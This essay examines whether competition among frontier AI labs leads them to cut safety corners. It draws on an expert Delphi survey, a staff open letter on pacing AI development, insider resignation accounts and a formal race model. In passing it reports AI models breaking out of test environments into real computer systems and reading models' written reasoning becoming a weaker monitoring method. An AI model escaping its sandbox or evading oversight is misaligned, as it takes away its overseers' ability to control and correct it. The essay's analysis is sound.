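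*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", meaning an AI race among developers or states.

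Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would lead to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

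The experts then assumed that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The figure for competition fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell by about as much, from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting figures have more room to fall, but that can't explain why competition, which started lower, fell by a larger proportion. The experts may have thought racing was easier to fix than the other dangers. But the scenario also assumes away much of the difficulty, because people worry that a race stops companies and governments from making such efforts.

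The experts' ratings are good evidence that many specialists take racing seriously, but weak evidence that racing makes labs careless. The definition they received already included the claim that competition raises "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so they were estimating the size of an effect they had to assume existed. They also rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and people who specialize in a danger tend to think it is large. When the whole panel picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices.

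The panel is also not independent of the earlier literature on AI races. Stephen Cave took part, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and The Anh Han are among the study's co-authors. Most importantly, the panelists were experts on AI risk from universities, government, civil society and industry. They gave the developers of general-purpose AI a high share of responsibility for nearly every risk, but their answers don't show whether those developers feel responsible.

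### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

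The signatories said that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". People could sign this statement whether or not they thought the labs also had a racing norm.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, with names, employers and comments. Andrew Trask's post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening.

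| Employer | Signatories in the early copy | Share of all signatories | Trask's estimate of the share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

Trask's percentages are rough. He took staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs, and counted recruiters and salespeople along with researchers. If half of Anthropic's employees do technical work and nearly all its signatories come from that half, almost a fifth of its technical staff had signed. His percentage for Google is probably too high, because he seems to have divided signatories from all of Google by the headcount of Google DeepMind alone. The early list includes, for example, a security officer from Google Cloud.

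Even on a generous estimate, most employees of every lab did not sign. Some will have disagreed with the letter, while others were on holiday, hadn't heard of it, or dislike signing things. Nearly 200 more people signed in the first five days, so people missing on the first day had often just not signed yet. Mowshowitz noticed that no xAI employees seem to have signed. Meta was the conspicuous absence in 2023, when Time reported that none of its employees had signed that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Three years later, Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

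For many employees, signing took little courage. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders had signed, and the company publicly supported the letter. OpenAI also endorsed its aim, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Still, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid reporters or abuse on X.

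The letter's wording also made it easy to agree with. Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, points out that people could sign it without wanting a slowdown now and without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it was "softpedaling" for much the same reason. Because the text accommodates different views, readers can infer less from a signature. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The letter also appeared soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so some people may have signed out of alarm at that incident, without a settled view about racing.

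Developers can dislike a race and still take part in it. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, signed the letter and wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He did not say that he would train the models more slowly, and the letter gave him no reason to. If the signatories are right about competitive pressure, a lab that slowed down alone would mostly lose its position to the others. The letter is therefore strong evidence that many developers would welcome a way to slow down together, but almost no evidence about what they do when two more weeks of testing would put their own lab behind.

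### Seventy comments

Of the seventy people on the first day's list who left a public comment, eighteen clearly blamed a race or competition, and about six more came close to doing so. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Swante Scholz of Google was unusual in mentioning an employer: "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

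Between a quarter and a third of the commenters brought up competition, a far larger share than in the researcher survey. Part of the difference must come from the letter, because the commenters had just read in it that competition was the problem. Most of the others wrote about the pace of progress, or about the need for international rules, without saying what drives the pace.

Only three commenters named China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China a much larger threat than competition among American labs, and feared that it would lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks". Jeff Klingner and Michael Thiessen, both of Google, mentioned China as a possible partner in slowing down. The comments may underrepresent engineers who race because of China, since a person who thinks that America must beat China at any cost had little reason to sign. Dylan Moore of OpenAI,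 who did sign, wrote that the United States should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Many more people who did not sign may share that view.

Three commenters came close to saying that safety work already suffers. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that it feels as if all the labs are "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that safety gets brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, had seen the pace put "pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", which falls short of saying that anyone had cut them. None of the three described a particular test that a lab had shortened or dropped. (Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months, but he was complaining about the speed of progress,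 not about managers refusing them time.)

The lack of allegations in the comments does not show that cuts are rare. Nearly all the commenters gave their names and employers on a page that journalists were certain to read. Someone who knew of a skipped test would have good reasons, perhaps including legal ones, not to mention it there. None of the five anonymous comments alleges a cut either, but five is too few to support a conclusion.

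The commenters also wrote about incentives, companies and countries, but said almost nothing about status. Nobody described losing a colleague's respect for urging delay, or admiring people who ship fast. That fits the view that race thinking comes mainly from competitive pressure, though engineers may not notice a norm they have absorbed, and people are unlikely to discuss office prestige in a comment on a petition. Race framing evidently comes naturally even to people who want the race to change, since Atwood's proposed remedy was "Make safety part of the race".

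### Do developers misjudge each other?

Suppose 70 of the 100 engineers on a team would welcome a request for two more weeks of testing, but each guesses that only 20 would. Each keeps quiet to avoid looking timid, and each takes the others' silence as proof that they want to ship. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately doubt a norm that they think most others hold.

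Some signers seem to have had something like this in mind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Klingner wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that the others also want to slow down. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) came with a similar explanation. Its organizers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make it widely known how many experts shared those concerns.

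The reaction to *Pacing the Frontier* partly supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support was greater than people like him had thought, and Daniel Kokotajlo revised his forecasts largely because of it. But both were outside the labs, so their surprise shows that outsiders had underestimated employees' doubts, not that employees had underestimated each other's.

Inside at least one lab, people appear to talk freely about their doubts. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Kokotajlo similarly describes a continuous argument about whether to stop. People who argue about something all day can hardly be ignorant of each other's views. Pluralistic ignorance seems more plausible between labs, where staff mostly see their competitors' launches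 and boasts and seldom hear their doubts. An engineer could easily conclude that her colleagues are worried and that everyone at a rival lab is reckless. If engineers did believe this, a list with 533 names from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI may have corrected their mistake.

If the race continues because developers don't know about their rivals' doubts, they should relax once they learn of them. In a prisoner's dilemma they would keep racing, because knowing about those doubts doesn't make racing any less advantageous. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the second situation, reporting that AI leaders agree that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no lab can risk slowing down alone. The labs kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

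The letter may still have had a milder effect on individuals. Hubinger, Pachocki and Coxon, who all spoke out in September, had signed it in July, and it is easier to criticize racing when hundreds of colleagues have publicly expressed the same worry. But people who speak out are also more likely to sign letters, so this is weak evidence that the letter influenced them.

Detecting pluralistic ignorance requires measuring both what people think and what they believe their colleagues think. O'Donovan and colleagues report only what people think. The signatures are also a partial measure of this, since they set a minimum for how many employees support preparing to slow down. A survey would come much closer to measuring both if it asked a random sample of staff at each lab whether they would think less of a colleague who requested two more weeks of testing, and how many of their colleagues they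 believe would.

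## What insiders report about competitive pressure

Nobody seems to have run such a survey, so the nearest substitute is what individual employees have said about their own labs. They can describe things outsiders never see, such as the reasons a manager gave for a deadline. But they tend to mix what they saw with what they concluded from it, and most had something to gain or lose by speaking.

### Accounts from OpenAI

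Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He witnessed those disagreements first-hand, but his claim about products is partly a guess at other people's motives. If the guess is right, it suggests competitive pressure more than rivalry, since a company needs products to win customers whether or not it dislikes its competitors. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and his account suited his new employer.

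Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had left the company after four years. He wrote that the labs were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium", in which even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would have to speed up because others could cut corners to catch up. This is a prisoner's dilemma argument, which someone who had never worked at a lab could also make. The passages Nolan quotes from Adler's post don't describe any case of OpenAI itself cutting corners.

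Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave better evidence of competitive pressure the same day. He said he would move up some of OpenAI's releases because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model. He did not say whether that would mean less time for testing.

Calvin French-Owen's account is useful because he had no grievance against OpenAI. He left in mid-2025 after about a year as an engineer and published an essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, that July. He proudly described how a small team built and launched Codex, the company's coding agent, in seven weeks of late nights and weekend work. He wrote that people at OpenAI tended to start on good ideas without waiting for permission and paid close attention to posts about the company on X. He also thought outsiders underestimated how many of his colleagues worked on safety, though he said they focused more on practical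 dangers such as abuse and bioweapons than on AI systems that might seek power.

French-Owen describes a workplace where people respect speed. But he had co-founded a software start-up, and much of what he admired would be normal at any start-up, including one not trying to build AGI. He did not report that the Codex team skipped any safety work to finish in seven weeks.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, published an essay in September 2026 that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in a commentary named after it, *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki wrote that unpublished OpenAI results led him to expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He also reported that one of the company's main safety methods, reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, was becoming less effective. He did not think any lab was ready to continue "responsibly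 scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios).

Pachocki's main reason to keep scaling anyway was that somebody has to build defences against other people's dangerous AI. He also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics, but puts other work first because of the urgency it feels about recursive self-improvement and about AI systems that could do alignment research. Mowshowitz blames competitive pressure for such choices, but Pachocki wrote only of urgency, which a person could feel even without competitors.

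Pachocki is the best informed of these witnesses about unreleased models, but he has strong reasons to choose his words carefully. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that its technology may soon be too powerful to control can frighten investors or impress them. OpenAI's behaviour is easier to interpret. On the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Nine days earlier, it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Pachocki had promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", so perhaps he thought this was not needed yet.

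### Accounts from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote to his colleagues that they "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Landymore also observes that people often use such letters to advertise their next venture, but Sharma hoped to study poetry, so he was probably sincere. His letter is still nearly useless as evidence about competition, because readers cannot tell who applied the pressure or what anyone set aside.

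Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 drew more than 115 million views on X, spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his comparison of the two companies. At OpenAI, he wrote, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

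If Coxon is right, explaining the danger to OpenAI's engineers should make them more cautious, but explaining it to Anthropic's could make them hurry, because the worse the danger looks, the less they want to leave AI development to somebody else.

Coxon's contrast is probably too simple. OpenAI's chief scientist and at least some of the 330 OpenAI employees on the early list for *Pacing the Frontier* have clearly thought about the stakes. Coxon also knew OpenAI far better than Anthropic, where he had been for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

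In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So the most widely read resignation in the industry's history includes no first-hand report that competition had made Anthropic less safe. There may have been nothing to report, but Coxon could also have missed it, since four months is a short time and a pretraining researcher works far from the people who test a finished model before release.

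Coxon's criticism seems unusually free of self-interest. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a high valuation. He still owns OpenAI shares and could in theory profit from damage to Anthropic, its main rival, but he attacked both companies in the same sentence.

Two people who still work at Anthropic partly backed him. Evan Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also wrote that senior employees are the most worried. If so, a lack of concern among the people with the most power to slow down can't explain why the labs keep building.

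Shaya Zarkesh came closest to describing a racing norm, in which delay needs an excuse. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. His account is unusual because he attributed this high bar to his colleagues' belief that keeping Anthropic ahead was the altruistic thing to do. By his account, they did not look down on caution or admire speed for its own sake.

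Zarkesh describes an atmosphere but gives no example of a meeting where someone asked for time and was refused. The decisions he cites, such as Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, are already public. He seems unlikely to be embittered, since he gives the company a good deal of credit, and he had worked there long enough to own vested shares if the six-month rule that Coxon described also applied to him. But he also has an interest in believing he was right to leave. He writes perceptively about how uncomfortable it is for people who stay to consider that their work may do harm, and people who have given up a good job may feel the same discomfort at the thought that the work was fine.

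### Why a careful lab might feel it has to lead

Coxon, Marks and Zarkesh describe versions of one argument. In full, it goes like this:

1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than the others who would build it.
3. So the world is safer if we are ahead.
4. So anything that delays us is itself a risk.

A manager who accepts all four steps has a moral reason to refuse the engineer her two weeks of testing, and could do so without being greedy or vain.

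"Somebody will build it anyway" can mean that no single lab could prevent the technology by abstaining, which is very likely true. It can also mean that nobody could slow it down even by acting together, which is much more doubtful. More than a thousand lab employees evidently did not believe the second claim when they signed a letter about pacing. People also jump from the first claim to the second when they talk about countries. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", but that does not settle whether China would pause as part of a deal.

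Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, a lab at the frontier helps determine when. Dario Amodei grants this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese companies better models to learn from through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

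Staff at every lab can believe they are more careful than their rivals, but only one lab can be right. Ben Thompson, who wrote Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, says Anthropic really believes nobody else is "sufficiently concerned about the dangers", and that this belief excuses "decision after decision". White reproduces the passage in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*. Pachocki's essay is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief.

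The evidence on whether Anthropic is in fact more careful is mixed. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company on the forum LessWrong, considers it obvious in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's models have fewer everyday alignment faults than OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI's models did better in Arena's preliminary alignment ranking. Huamani (2026) recalls in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that in the summer of 2026 the two companies announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

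Even a real difference in carefulness may be too small to justify a race. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster if the careful lab gets to superintelligence first and a 15% chance if a rival does. Suppose too that racing raises the careful lab's chance of being first from 30% to 50%. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows what matters:

reduction in risk = (0.50 − 0.30) × (15% − 10%) = 1 percentage point

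If the careful lab's racing also makes other labs hurry, and this adds more than one percentage point to the risk whoever wins, then the lab has made the world more dangerous, even though it was trying to reduce the danger. But if the careful lab could get its own risk down to 1%, racing would reduce the overall risk by 2.8 points and might well be worth it.

Much therefore depends on how much safer a careful developer can make superintelligence. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet is a reason to agree, because a lab without a plan cannot know that its risk would be 1% and not 10%.

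### What a lead is for

Scott Alexander argues in *Against SURA* (2026) that a lead can reduce risk if the lab uses it to pause and work on safety. (SURA is short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a careful company must stop regardless of what its competitors do.) He would prefer a global pause that lasts for decades. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, then stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts. They would use that time to work on alignment with the help of very advanced AI, and release their own system at the last moment before the others caught up. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

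CA23 believes that Anthropic is following a plan of this type, though the company has never announced one. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, after which it will pause, use up its lead on alignment research, then build superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would prevent anyone else from causing a catastrophe.

CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed but makes six points in its favour. The strategy is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full. If the risk from misaligned AI is negligible, it may be the best plan available. People today are not especially moral, which might be a reason to want Anthropic to gain power. Anthropic's models have fewer alignment faults, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

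Some of these points are stronger than others. The influence over policy is real, since few legislators would circulate a draft AI bill from a company nobody had heard of. The point about human morality seems weak, because Anthropic's employees are human too and great power is unlikely to improve them. The point about negligible risk is the most awkward for the company. Many of its staff joined because they feared misaligned AI, and on CA23's account the strategy looks best if that fear is mistaken. (A careful lab might still be better at preventing misuse.)

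CA23 argues against the strategy on the grounds that Anthropic is heading for a lead of less than a month. A lead that short would also undermine Alexander's plan if the other careful companies were no further ahead of the careless ones. The engineer's two weeks would use up at least half of it, so granting her request looks like a major sacrifice. But the lead was meant to leave time for requests like hers. A lab that treats every delay as a danger will protect its lead until it has no time left to use it. So "Anything that delays us is itself a risk" can't be right as a general rule, even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument. At most, it supports saving delays for when they will do the most good, and nobody knows when that will be.

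Amodei also rejects the general rule. He writes that his "race to the top" relies on "market-like forces" to get others to follow Anthropic's example, and does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Nathan Calvin compared that account with Anthropic's record in the list that drew Amodei's long reply. Mowshowitz sets out the list's nine items, four of which are about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the company's report that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development work. Others are about changes to Anthropic's safety framework. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's remark about second place, and to a letter in which the company told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

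Amodei answered that the items about speed were ordinary business and predated the call for pacing. He defended the changes to the safety framework as necessary flexibility. He conceded some mistakes, including the remark, the letter and a draft bill, but thought the sacrifices on his own list far outweighed Calvin's items. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot, but believes that in several cases other considerations left it no choice.

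The "ordinary business" defence is revealing because Calvin's complaint was that Anthropic behaves like any company in its position while saying that it is different. Any such company would buy computing power. Amodei's list of sacrifices is a fair answer to the complaint, because a company that cared only about winning would not have made them.

Amodei argues from experience that other labs follow Anthropic's example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. The mechanism is believable, and is an example of competition favouring safety. But the evidence is one man's impression of what happened inside other companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without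 adopting it.

Competition for recruits can only spread safety practices that job candidates know about. A lab's published risk reports might attract recruits, and rivals might then publish their own. But a candidate can't know whether a lab gave its last model two more weeks of testing, so no rival loses a recruit for failing to match it. The race to the top is likely to improve what labs publish much more than what they do in private when they are short of time.

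Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. By his account, then, Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" was an overstatement. To decide whether the lead is worth what a lab gives up to keep it, one would need to know how much influence the lab would lose by dropping to second, and nobody has estimated that.

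### An incentive to think badly of rivals

Zarkesh's main objection is that a lab that justifies its speed by saying its rivals are careless gives its staff a reason to keep believing it. "The more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors", he writes, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. Evidence that OpenAI is careful would therefore weaken Anthropic's reason to race, so Anthropic's staff have a motive to explain that evidence away.

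His example is the figures OpenAI published in the autumn of 2026 on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Labs guard these numbers closely because they reveal how fast the underlying models are improving. For the same reason, labs that agreed to limit their speed could use them as a common gauge. Zarkesh calls the publication "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Amodei gave it a single sentence in his essay, which Zarkesh considered dismissive. Zarkesh wrote, in effect, that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence.

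Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may have expected a limit based on perplexity to favour OpenAI. Nearly any safety measure a company proposes will suit it better than some alternative would, so a suspicious competitor can nearly always find a tactical motive, and will sometimes be right. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits while its leaders were calling for caution. Anthropic's founders also had their own experience of OpenAI to go on. A low opinion of a rival may be accurate, but Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff would find it hard to notice if theirs stopped being so.

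The same suspicion exists between countries. When Pachocki called for a slowdown, Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) interpreted it as an attempt to slow China down. Pachocki had argued both that OpenAI needed stronger models for defence and that everyone should go more slowly, and the commentary predicted that only the stronger models would materialise. It also argued that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. Even a sincere appeal from the leading company looks much like a trick to those trying to catch up.

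Zarkesh says the pessimism is directed "especially" at Sam Altman and OpenAI, which sounds personal. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that it helped people justify pressing on. Neither describes rivalry in the strict sense, where people want to beat OpenAI for the pleasure of it. Their colleagues seem mostly to have feared what OpenAI would do if it won. The difference may be small in practice, since both attitudes make it painful to let a particular competitor get ahead. But fear of a careless winner, unlike rivalry, should fade as the competitor becomes more careful. A fair test would be whether Anthropic's staff relax as OpenAI publishes more.

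### Who speaks out

Testimony is the best available evidence of how people inside a lab justify their choices to each other. A leaderboard can't show that Anthropic's engineers think of speed as a duty, and a survey would reveal it only if it included the right question. The accounts also agree more than we would expect if the witnesses had invented them. Coxon and Marks did different jobs, and one was leaving while the other was staying, yet both described a fear of less responsible competitors. However, the accounts are not fully independent. Marks was replying to Coxon, and Zarkesh published his letter eleven weeks after Coxon's post received wide news coverage.

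It is much harder to say how typical such views are. Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* implies that Anthropic and OpenAI together employ roughly 15,000 people. Nearly all the testimony in this account comes from about ten of their current and former employees. Most had resigned, and people who resign in protest are more critical than those who stay. Their memories may also change afterwards. Zarkesh says he did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left, so his letter partly records what he came to think later, after making new friends and having hundreds of new conversations.

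People who stay have other reasons to slant their accounts. They own shares, they like their colleagues, and they may need permission to speak publicly. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in a blog post, he disclosed that he had shown the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Few people are as open about this kind of review. Employers can also reinterpret what a critic said. After Coxon resigned, Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that Coxon had not mainly been talking about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost at once, according to Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*).

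Some accounts of this pressure come from former employees who still think well of the company, which makes them a little more credible. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in about 2023, titled his essay *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), yet he remembers a "fear-greed complex" there that paralyzed him. He now sees it throughout the San Francisco Bay Area. Fear and greed are roughly the two motives that Marks named, and Vendrov felt them years before Anthropic prepared to go public. But an engineer paralyzed by them might be as likely to delay a launch as to rush one.

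None of these witnesses, at either company, describes a particular safety test that a manager shortened because a competitor was close. Confidentiality may partly explain this, and so may their jobs, since few of them worked on the final checks before a release. Relying on critics also biases the evidence toward overstating the pressure, and more testimony from critics can't correct that, because an engineer who asks for two more weeks and gets them has no reason to resign or write an open letter about it.

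## Models of how rivalry changes the choice between speed and safety

A formal model lets us examine how a lab would behave if its staff felt differently about their rivals but everything else stayed the same. Witnesses can't tell us this. We assume that developers have certain motives, determine what they would do, then change one motive and compare the results. This can't show that anyone at a lab has those motives. But it can test the argument that money explains all the haste and culture adds nothing, because we can work out how much haste money alone would produce.

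### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later work most often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

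Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") represents rivalry in the model. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. So the laggard prefers to cut its precautions and overtake whenever

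s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't provoke this, which is s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader can go no higher than s = 0.2 without risking its lead, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.4, it can raise s to 0.5, and if e is 0.2, it can choose full safety. Each team's skill is the same in all three cases, and only the laggard's feelings about losing change. The laggard never wins, but its willingness to skimp on safety is enough to make the leader do the same. A calm lab with a small lead over a bitter rival would therefore choose a safety level close to that of a bitter lab.

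D/e is also the highest level of safety the leader can maintain. If the laggard has already dropped every precaution, the leader must keep its own safety below D to stay ahead, however small the enmity.

### More teams, and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide how capable each team is, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. A large µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

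| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With µ = 2, the average gap in capability between the top two is 0.67 when two teams compete and 0.33 when five do. But extra teams lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

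Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous in this model because a team that sees a rival close behind has reason to drop nearly all its precautions. A team without that knowledge can tell only that a small cut in precautions would slightly improve its chances of winning, which is often not worth the added risk. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if both enmity and the importance of skill are low. On this reasoning, a public ranking like Arena's, with only a few points between the top models, is close to the worst information to show people in a race.

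That conclusion relies on an unrealistic feature of the model. When both sides know their exact speeds, the smallest cut in safety can decide the race, so two equally capable teams take no precautions. Real developers can't predict who will win that precisely. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams who don't know their capabilities choose s = 0.5. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, starts from a very simple model of two equal players and similarly argues that unrealistic assumptions produce its safety race.

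### What enmity includes

A team's enmity, e, covers everything that makes a rival's safe success worse for the team than its own, including lost revenue. A high e therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike each other, and the formula gives no way to separate competitive pressure from rivalry.

The value of e depends on whose payoffs we measure. A company earns nothing if it loses a winner-takes-all market or if there is a disaster, so its e could be 1 on purely material grounds. For its employees, losing means a smaller fortune, while a disaster might mean death. Someone with ordinary selfish wishes should consider the disaster far worse, which puts their e close to 0. An engineer who acts as if e were high is either thinking as the company's agent, badly wants a particular rival to lose, or expects terrible consequences if that rival wins.

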